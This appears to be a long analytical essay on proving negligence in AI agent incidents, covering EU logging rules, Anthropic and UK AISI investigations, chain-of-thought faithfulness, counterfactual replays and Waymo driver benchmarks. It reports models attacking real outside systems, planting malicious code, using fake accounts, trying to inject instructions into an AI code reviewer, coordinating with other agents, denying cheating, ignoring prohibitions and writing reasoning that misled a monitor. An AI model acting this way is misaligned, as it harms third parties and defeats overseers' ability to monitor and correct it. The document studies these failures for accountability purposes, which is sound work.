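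These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping among the duties that the European Commission proposed to delay, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to National Law Review, include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

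A coding agent at a company like PocketOS would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so its deployer would have no duty under these articles to keep any logs. Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue, which in England is generally six years for a negligence claim under the Limitation Act 1980. Since Article 12 concerns "events" and doesn't mention reasoning, a provider could probably comply without storing any chain of thought.

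The European Union's amending law also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, order companies it supervises to keep data needed to check their compliance. Such an order could preserve evidence after a serious incident, but only if the company hasn't already deleted it.

### Anthropic's two explanations

The incidents that Anthropic found happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research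 model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down.

On 30 July, Anthropic first reported that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools). This assessment relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

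On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, so it now faults both the models and the set-up.

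The main evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool call result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had described only 1.1 percent as signs of the real internet and 72 percent as part of a simulation. It did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

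These figures probably exaggerate the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. The original model had also read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to discount signs that it did. The copies hadn't seen that prompt. Yet the prompt doesn't excuse everything that followed. Mythos 5 spent hours trying to register accounts and even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to require. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic called its assessment of the situation "not only biased but also negligent", presumably in the everyday sense rather than the legal one.

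The research model ran such tests but still reached the wrong conclusion. In its chain of thought, it treated 31 percent of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy judging the same evidence treated 66 percent that way. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It described the target in its chain of thought as a real website with real users, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

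Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Whether the agent sincerely held its belief may not matter much for breach, since sincerity was no defence in Vaughan v Menlove. If a court applied the same rule to an agent, the tool results would matter more than the chain of thought, because they show what evidence the agent had and so whether its belief was reasonable.

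### Questioning an agent afterwards

An investigator can also ask the agent what it was doing. Anthropic did this by cutting the transcripts off at chosen points, inserting a question from a human and collecting the model's answers. This is more controlled than the way Crane questioned the agent after the PocketOS deletion, because the investigator can choose the moment and ask many times. But the answers varied with things that should have been irrelevant.

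When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, the answer depended heavily on the point in the transcript. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. By its 250th action, the figure was about 15 percent. It fell to nearly zero after the first compaction and was still near zero when the model published the package. After the second compaction it jumped to about 40 percent, then settled around 30 percent. An investigator who questioned the model only at the end would conclude that it had some doubts, even though it expressed almost none when it published the package.

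Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, in 27 percent of answers compared with 13 percent normally. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but the difference suggests that the model holds back such concerns when it expects people to read them. If so, a formal interview by an investigator may be a poor way to learn about those concerns.

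A general question such as "What's going on?" also often got a different answer from a pointed one about the real internet. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of answers that it was authorised to access the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorised. Lawyers would call this a leading question, so the concession, though correct, doesn't prove that the model knew during the attack that it lacked authorisation. It may have worked that out from the question, or agreed with what the question implied.

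When Mythos 5 admitted there was some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent.

The UK institute's experiments on Mythos 5 had similar results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the original test. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model shows simulation awareness, meaning it says it believes its surroundings are a test.

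Models may also deny what they have done. The same institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One common test plants a hint in a question, such as a note suggesting which answer is right. If the model switches to the suggested answer, researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing. Their chains of thought revealed reliance on hints less than 20 percent of the time. Other studies it cites found that reasoning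 models' chains of thought are still more faithful than those of models without that training.

Another kind of test alters the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. If a planted mistake doesn't change the answer, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that a model's written reasoning influences its answer more on computationally heavy problems, and in models trained for reasoning. This could make some parts of an agent's chain of thought more trustworthy than others. Mythos 5 probably needed its written reasoning to plan a long series of account registrations, but it didn't need to work anything out to repeat that the internet was simulated.

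Errors in an agent's stated reasons are also likely to favor the agent. *One Faithful Pass* points out that training rewards models for giving reasons that human evaluators find acceptable. A model trained this way may learn to write good justifications whether or not they influenced what it did. An investigator should therefore be more suspicious of a reason that excuses the agent than of one that counts against it.

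Omissions are harder to spot. *Lie to Me* separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the chain of thought to oversee the model. A chain of thought can look faithful but leave out the factor that mattered most. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the text it shows users. If so, an investigator should ask the developer for the original chain of thought instead of relying on the summary a customer saw.

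### Why investigators still rely on it

Despite these findings, Anthropic trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, such as interpretability tools and experiments with edited transcripts. Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting chains of thought and follow-up answers, while the other methods are sensitive to technical details and leave more room for interpretation. Familiarity is a fairly weak reason, since the researchers were presumably just as familiar with chains of thought in July, when they got the diagnosis wrong.

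A better reason is that the chain of thought can contain evidence missing from the rest of the log, including the list of commands. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, before deciding that it was probably in a simulation. This shows that the model could recognise the harm and at which step it dismissed the concern. Opus 4.7's remarks about real users rule out the excuse that it thought the website was fake.

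The chain of thought can also clear an agent of suspicion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't prove a model had bad aims, and that researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. An investigator who ignored the model's reasoning would have more trouble finding such explanations.

Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software show both the value and the danger of reading an agent's chain of thought. The monitor, itself an AI model, read the incident transcripts and flagged actions that seemed harmful. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, which persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 percent. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written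 about the harm it was causing. The commands and results alone raised no flags. Human investigators could be misled in the same way, so it would make sense for one person to read the log without the chain of thought before another reads all of it.

What the PocketOS agent wrote just before it sent the delete command would be better evidence than the list of broken rules it gave Crane afterwards, but it would still need checking. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the agent had written that the volume was safe to delete because it held only test data. If the agent still sent the command after being shown that the volume held live customer records, its stated reason was not the real one.

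## Can the incident be run again with one fact changed?

That test is a simple form of counterfactual replay, in which an investigator restarts an agent from a point in its log with one thing changed and records what it does next. This can't be done with a human defendant. A court that wants to know whether a driver would have braked for a bigger warning sign can only ask the driver, who now knows about the crash and has reasons to say yes. A model has no memory of the incident except what the investigator loads from the log, so the investigator can repeat the replay many times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

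### How a replay works

An investigator replaying the PocketOS deletion would go through seven steps:

1. Choose the decision point. Candidates include the moment the agent found the token and the moment just before it sent the delete command.
2. Restore the history, so that the model receives the same instructions, reasoning, commands and results that it had at that point. If compaction had already replaced the early history, the model gets only the summary.
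3. Change one thing. The investigator might add a line to an earlier tool result showing that the volume held live customer records.
4. Simulate the tools. Nobody wants the agent to delete a second database, so another program, usually a second AI model, writes the replies that Railway's servers would have sent.
5. Draw many continuations from the same point, which researchers call resampling. Chance enters a model's choice of words, so a single replay proves little.
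6. Grade each continuation by whether it contains the harmful action.
7. Compare the rate of harmful actions with the rate in replays of the unedited log.

Let h stand for the history up to the decision point. The harm rate p(h) is the probability that the agent, continuing from h, takes the harmful action within a set number of steps. If h′ is the edited history, the effect of the edit is

p(h′) − p(h).

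Suppose 30 of 40 unedited replays end in a deletion, but only 6 of 40 do when a line mentioning live customer records is added to the log. The line lowers the estimated harm rate from 75 to 15 percent, a drop of 60 percentage points. The unedited replays matter as much as the edited ones, because if only 7 of them had ended in a deletion, the added line would have made almost no difference.

An investigator can change four kinds of thing, and each bears mainly on one of the elements of negligence:

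| What the investigator changes | Example from PocketOS | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| The facts available to the agent | A tool result shows that the volume holds live data | Breach: did the agent ignore evidence that would have stopped a careful actor? |
| The instructions | The task itself repeats the ban on destructive commands | Causation: would a clearer instruction have prevented the loss? |
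| The safeguards | The coding tool asks a person to approve the deletion | Causation: would the missing safeguard have prevented the loss? |
| The model | A different coding model takes over at the same point | Breach: could the developer have built, or the deployer chosen, a more careful agent? |

The division isn't strict. A changed fact can bear on causation if the complaint is that somebody failed to give the agent that fact. A result about causation can also bear on breach through Hand's formula, since it shows how far a precaution reduces the risk. But a replay starts from a situation that has already gone wrong, and Hand's P covers every task the agent performs, so the calculation also requires knowing how often the situation arises, which a replay can't show. If a precaution cuts the harm rate by 60 percentage points in that situation, and the situation arises once in 2,000 tasks,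 the precaution lowers P by only 0.03 percentage points. With $200,000 at stake, it is still worth $60 per task.

### What stopped Mythos 5 and what did not

Anthropic replayed the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while describing the internet as simulated. The natural defence is that the agent honestly mistook the real internet for a simulation. If so, better evidence that it was real should have stopped the agent.

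Anthropic restarted the model at action 58, when it was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package. Researchers edited the tool results to make the setting look more real or more fake, for instance by changing certificate details, and let the model run for five turns. At action 67, the realistic cues raised from about 11 percent to 88 percent the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real, but they made no clear difference to its actions. It acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays from action 67, whether the cues were realistic, fake or absent, and in roughly 74 to 89 percent from action 58. In one replay it wrote that it had found either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

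A blunter edit did work. Researchers added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model's belief about its surroundings did affect its behaviour, but only once the evidence was unambiguous.

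This is a poor standard of care. When Anthropic asked the model at action 81 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 percent, then 1 or 2 percent when challenged. Suppose a malicious package would do $10,000 of damage to strangers if the index were real. Even at 1 percent, the expected loss is $100, and checking would have taken only a few test commands. A careful actor doesn't need certainty before stopping to check, so the honest-mistake defence fails on the model's own estimates, though these may be unreliable because its answers changed so easily.

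Instructions worked better than evidence, but their effect weakened within a few turns. Researchers inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and measured how often the model stopped immediately. It never did so without the message. It stopped 90 percent of the time when it had just read the message, 55 percent after one intervening turn of its own activity, 45 percent after two, and 40 percent after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

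PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive commands, but if the agent read them only at the start, it may have done so many turns before it sent the deletion. The comparison is loose because a coding tool may place its standing rules more prominently than a passing user message. Still, a deployer who cites a written rule as proof of reasonable care must account for evidence that a model can follow a rule right after receiving it and break it shortly afterwards. A reminder just before each risky command might help more, but a deployer who adds one might as well require approval.

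Replays can also show which explanation of an incident is wrong. In the unedited replays of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, the model engaged the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding a domain registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the figure, to 67 percent, because the model already thought the company was real. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those replays the model read from the system without changing anything. A firmer note from the user cut it to zero. The model lacked a clear sign that it had no permission, so a warning that the company was real would have been the wrong precaution.

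The most useful result for a claimant comes from the internal research model, whose own target had shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When replayed from the later point where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the lack of an exit contributed to the break-in, and an exit is an easy precaution to add. But the exit has to work. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task, and a misconfiguration blocked the command. It tried to abort seven more times and ended up attacking somebody else's machine.

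Anthropic also tested safeguards. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool, checks each action an agent proposes and refuses those that look dangerous. It would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. The damage prevented can't be calculated from these percentages alone, because it also depends on how the agent reacts to a refusal. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually dropped its attack on the real company when refused, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again. A claimant who says that a confirmation step would have prevented a loss should therefore replay what happens after the refusal.

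### The UK institute's incident

The incident in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests is a harder case, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge, with seven models and two simulated networks. The institute had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, on 28 July 2026, and then searched the logs. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17.

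In the worst run, which involved fake accounts, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When those failed, it chose a public software project as a way into its target without properly checking that the two were connected. The project belonged to a developer who had nothing to do with the test. Another person noticed that the submitted code was malicious, and nobody approved it. The institute found no resulting harm, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

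The institute could have done several things differently. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such a prompt. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was solvable as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

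Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited a compaction summary, which a model treats as its own notes. A planted fact therefore looks like something the agent learned earlier and is less suspicious than a sudden announcement mid-task.

The original summary referred to real people as "personas" and described parts of the setting as simulated, so the researchers first replaced this wording with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developer's account was much older than the exercise, that only a coincidental keyword match linked it to the target, that it was outside the authorised scope, and that an attack would affect real people. Another was that nothing in the target network used the project's software, so the attack could not achieve its purpose. The researchers ran 25 replays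 with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, each lasting up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it carried on in every replay, including all 25 with the full 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section that was headed with an order not to attack and told the agent to undo what it had already done. It still carried on in 3 of 25 replays.

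These counts are a little weaker as evidence against the agent than they look. "Carrying on" includes preparing an attack as well as making one. The edited summary also kept a ranked list of next steps that included the malicious code change, so the agent's notes contradicted each other. The researchers also point out that a prohibition would normally come from the user or the system prompt rather than a summary. But a careful person whose notes contained both a plan to attack a stranger and an instruction not to would at least stop to ask which was right.

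The replays suggest that better information about the developer would not have prevented the attack, but that an explicit prohibition probably would have. Whether omitting the prohibition was a breach is a separate question from causation. The institute had to decide whether to include one before July 2026, and in its report it described the incident as the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without prompting. Anyone who ran the same test with the same open instructions in August would have had much less of an excuse.

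### How much can 25 replays prove?

Three out of 25 is 12 percent, but another 25 replays would probably give a different count. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The simplest textbook formula works badly for small samples. Here it gives a range from −1 to 25 percent, and a harm rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

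[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula p is the observed rate, n is the number of replays, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 25:

- The first part is 0.12 + 3.84/50 = 0.197.
- The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.00422 + 0.00154) = 0.149.
- The divisor is 1 + 3.84/25 = 1.154.

The interval therefore runs from (0.197 − 0.149) ÷ 1.154 to (0.197 + 0.149) ÷ 1.154, or about 4 to 30 percent. For the result without the prohibition, 25 out of 25, the same formula gives about 87 to 100 percent. The ranges are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

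The size of the remaining risk is much less certain. An instruction that still leaves a 4 percent chance of an attack is a very different precaution from one that leaves a 30 percent chance, but 25 replays are too few to distinguish between them. Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either side of 12 percent would take roughly 450 replays. A developer could afford that, and perhaps so could an insurer facing a large claim.

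The interval also covers only one kind of error. It doesn't account for unrealistic simulated replies or incorrect grading. All the continuations start from one log, so even a large number of them gives little evidence of how the agent would behave in a different incident.

### What "would have done" means when the agent acts at random

Lawyers ask what a defendant would have done if the circumstances had been different. For an AI agent, the answer is a probability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 original runs of Mythos 5. It would therefore be incorrect to say simply that the model would or would not have misbehaved when facing that challenge.

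Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent draws from one set-up. They didn't fully meet that condition, because they used different networks and some had the faulty prompt. AISI also reports that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. One bad run can therefore make another more likely, so the real uncertainty is wider than that interval.

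The misconduct varied too. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the other eight runs, the agent repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password in six of them and tried to slip instructions to an AI code reviewer in five. The campaign against the software developer happened in only one of 43 runs. Yet when the researchers restarted that run just before the code change, the agent carried on every time.

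Both figures can be right because the replays start at different points. By the later point, Mythos 5 had already created accounts, chosen a victim and planned its next steps. A claimant will want to start the replay late, when the attack looks inevitable, and a defendant will want to start it early, when the attack looks like a freak event. A fair rule would be to start where the alleged carelessness occurred. If the complaint is that the institute left the internet open, the replay should begin with the task. If the complaint is that nothing checked the code before it went out, the replay should begin at the later point.

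Randomness also complicates causation, which English and American civil courts treat as proved if it is more likely than not. Suppose an agent causes harm in 20 percent of replays without a certain precaution and in 15 percent with it. Replaying the incident with nothing changed would avoid the harm 80 percent of the time, so the 85 percent chance of avoiding it with the precaution doesn't prove that omitting the precaution caused the harm. If it did, almost any omission would count as the cause of a rare accident.

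A better calculation asks how many of the harmful runs the precaution would have saved. Out of 100 runs, 20 go wrong without it and 15 with it, so it saves 5 of the 20, or 25 percent. In general, the share is

1 − p(h′)/p(h),

provided the precaution never causes harm in a run that would otherwise have been safe. The result exceeds one half only if the precaution cuts the harm rate by more than half. American judges have used the same arithmetic for medicines. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

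The institute's prohibition passes this test easily. It cut the harm rate from 100 to 12 percent, so it would have prevented 88 percent of the harmful runs, and about 70 percent even if the true remaining rate were at the top of its interval. Most precautions will look weaker, because few incidents have a harm rate near 100 percent without the precaution.

Chance also affects how much credit an agent deserves for stopping. Anthropic's research model eventually recognised a real company's name and ended its attack, apparently of its own accord. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68 percent of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it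 might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

In the same experiment, the model backed off every time when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated. But a neutral opening sentence, with no information about the model's surroundings, also raised the back-off rate, from 5.5 to 14 percent. Inserting text into a model's reasoning can change its behaviour regardless of the text's content, so the neutral version is the fair baseline.

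### Where a replay departs from the incident

An investigator first has to find the decision point, which is difficult in a log of 2,000 actions, and several research groups have tried to automate the search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and their best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. Models have improved greatly since, so these figures are probably out of date. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a more direct method, replacing steps with corrected ones and rerunning the task until the outcome changes. This works when a task has a clear right answer. In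 the PocketOS case, the earliest correctable step might be opening an unrelated file and reading a token from it. Many engineers would do that without hesitation, so the step that caused the loss is not necessarily the careless one.

A replayed agent inherits everything it did before the decision point, and Anthropic warns that some misconduct in its replays may continue earlier misconduct. The institute's replays contain evidence of this. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the developer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in its notes. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, review what the agent had learned along the way. The new evidence counted against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favour of one in only one run. A fact that fails to stop an agent late in a run might have stopped it on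 the first day, so a replay from a late point can understate the value of an early warning.

Simulating the whole task from the beginning avoids that problem, but the resulting rates may not match those in real runs. In Anthropic's full simulations of the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. In the institute's real runs, the rate for unsanctioned actions of any kind was 21 percent. The two rates don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed and Anthropic's version included an AI auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour. But telling a court that Mythos 5 does serious harm in 82 percent of such tasks would badly misrepresent the evidence.

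AI models do most of the simulation and grading in these experiments. In the institute's study, Opus 5 did both. A defendant's lawyer would point out that the same model created the simulated world and judged what happened in it, while a claimant's lawyer would point out that the same company built both that model and the one under investigation. Anthropic could not check all its graders' decisions by hand, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. If a grader missed one attack in ten, the institute's rates of 100 and 12 percent would be measured as 90 and about 11 percent, and the effect would still be obvious.

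But comparisons are only reliable if the grader makes the same mistakes in both groups. An edit that leads the agent to write longer excuses could also mislead the grader more often, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitoring software. For a single lawsuit, people can solve this by reading the continuations themselves, which would be tedious but manageable with fifty of them.

Investigators might also hope to reproduce the incident exactly before changing anything, but turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words is not enough. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences that can eventually change a word. The researchers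 asked one model the same question 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the software ran more slowly.

If a developer used such software in its live service and kept the model version and settings, an investigator could check that a log was genuine by regenerating it. This would catch false entries that a hash chain misses. Regenerating the log would not establish what the agent would have done given a different fact. Changing a line alters the probabilities of everything that follows, so even with the same random numbers, the new run is only one of many possible outcomes.

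All of this requires the original model. A replay with its successor shows what the successor would do, which is evidence about alternatives to the agent that caused the loss, not about that agent. If the developer has retired the original, a claimant might need a court order to get it running again. A claimant's lawyers should therefore ask the developer to keep the model available no later than they ask for the logs.

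The hardest problem is that the agent may notice that it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results. In a larger set of simulated hacking tasks, it correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If an agent attacks a target that it correctly believes is fake, the replay does not show that it would attack a real one.

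The bias can make a replay overstate the danger, if the model thinks nothing is real and behaves worse than it would in the world, or understate it, if the model suspects that researchers are testing its conduct and behaves better. Neither problem seems severe for Mythos 5. It considered whether its tool results might be simulated in only 9 percent of the incident replays, and it raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs on the larger set of tasks. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what those tasks were for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned alignment, so the lack of any mention in the chain of thought doesn't prove that a model suspected nothing.

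Agents also write that they might be in a simulation while doing real work. OpenAI reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. A defendant therefore can't dismiss a replay just because the agent once wrote such a statement. A better approach is to compare how often these statements appear in the replays and in the original log. If the rates are similar, the objection is weak.

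Developers are working on more convincing simulations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily one can tell a simulated audit from real use, and a test of whether giving the simulator resources from real deployments makes the audit more realistic. Models are also getting better at noticing simulations, and the institute saw this awareness rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Investigators may therefore find it easier to replay an incident involving an older agent, if its developer still has it, than one involving a new agent.

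## Would a competent human have done better?

A replay can show that one more fact or instruction would have stopped an agent, but not whether a careful actor would have stopped without it. The traditional legal test for that is what a competent human would have done in the same position. Engineers have taken this comparison furthest with self-driving cars, because there is a huge amount of data on how people drive and how often they crash.

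The easiest way to answer this question is to compare crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, found 68 percent fewer crashes in four cities, counting only collisions that police would normally attend, according to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Both figures can be right, because they count different kinds of crash. But as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains, companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders depend on figures that the companies volunteer.

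Crash rates help a regulator decide whether to allow driverless taxis at all, but they are little help in judging a single crash. A taxi driver who hits somebody while reading a text message has been careless, even after thirty years with a clean record, and a terrible driver can be blameless in a particular collision. To judge breach, an investigator has to know what a competent human would have done on that street in those few seconds.

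### A driver who never looks away

Waymo estimates whether a competent human would have done better by using a reference driver model, which is a computer model of such a driver. Its best-known model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, who is always sober, awake and looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such person exists, since everybody looks away from the road sometimes.

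The model must specify when the driver reacts and what the driver then does. Older models used a fixed reaction time, which works in a laboratory test where a light comes on. In traffic, it is often unclear when to start timing, and people react faster to a sudden danger than to one that builds up slowly. In Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), NIEON starts timing when something violates the driver's expectations. Analysts mark by hand where the surprising evidence begins and ends, and a statistical model fitted to real human driving converts that interval into a response time. NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without a swerve to the left or right. The software tries all three manoeuvres and keeps the one with the best outcome, which gives NIEON an advantage over a human driver, who has to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

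Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with the NIEON model on reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software took the place of drivers who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Of 36 crashes that the responding driver could have avoided, the software avoided 20 without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. In the other 16 it had to brake hard or swerve, and it avoided 12, against 10 for NIEON. This is modest evidence that the software responds better in emergencies, because the difference is two crashes and Waymo's own staff did the study.

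The 20 crashes that never became emergencies matter more, and NIEON had no part in them. It takes over only once a conflict has begun, at the speed the car is already travelling. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate emergency reactions from everything that comes before them. In one reconstruction, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the Waymo car's speed, which was at the limit. As a result, NIEON, which is meant to represent an ideal driver, had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver in the fatal crash.

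### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model (presumably NIEON), a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

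We can work out how much quicker the car must have been by assuming that both drivers brake at a constant 8 m/s². The distance needed to slow from speed v₁ to speed v₂ is (v₁² − v₂²) ÷ (2a), where a is the braking rate. 17 mph is 7.60 m/s, 14 mph is 6.26 m/s and 6 mph is 2.68 m/s.

- The car braked over (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 16 = 3.16 metres.
- The human would have braked over (7.60² − 6.26²) ÷ 16 = 1.16 metres.

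The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which is 0.26 seconds at 7.60 m/s. Waymo's claim implies that its car reacted about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have. That is easy to believe, and it mattered a lot for the child, since a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

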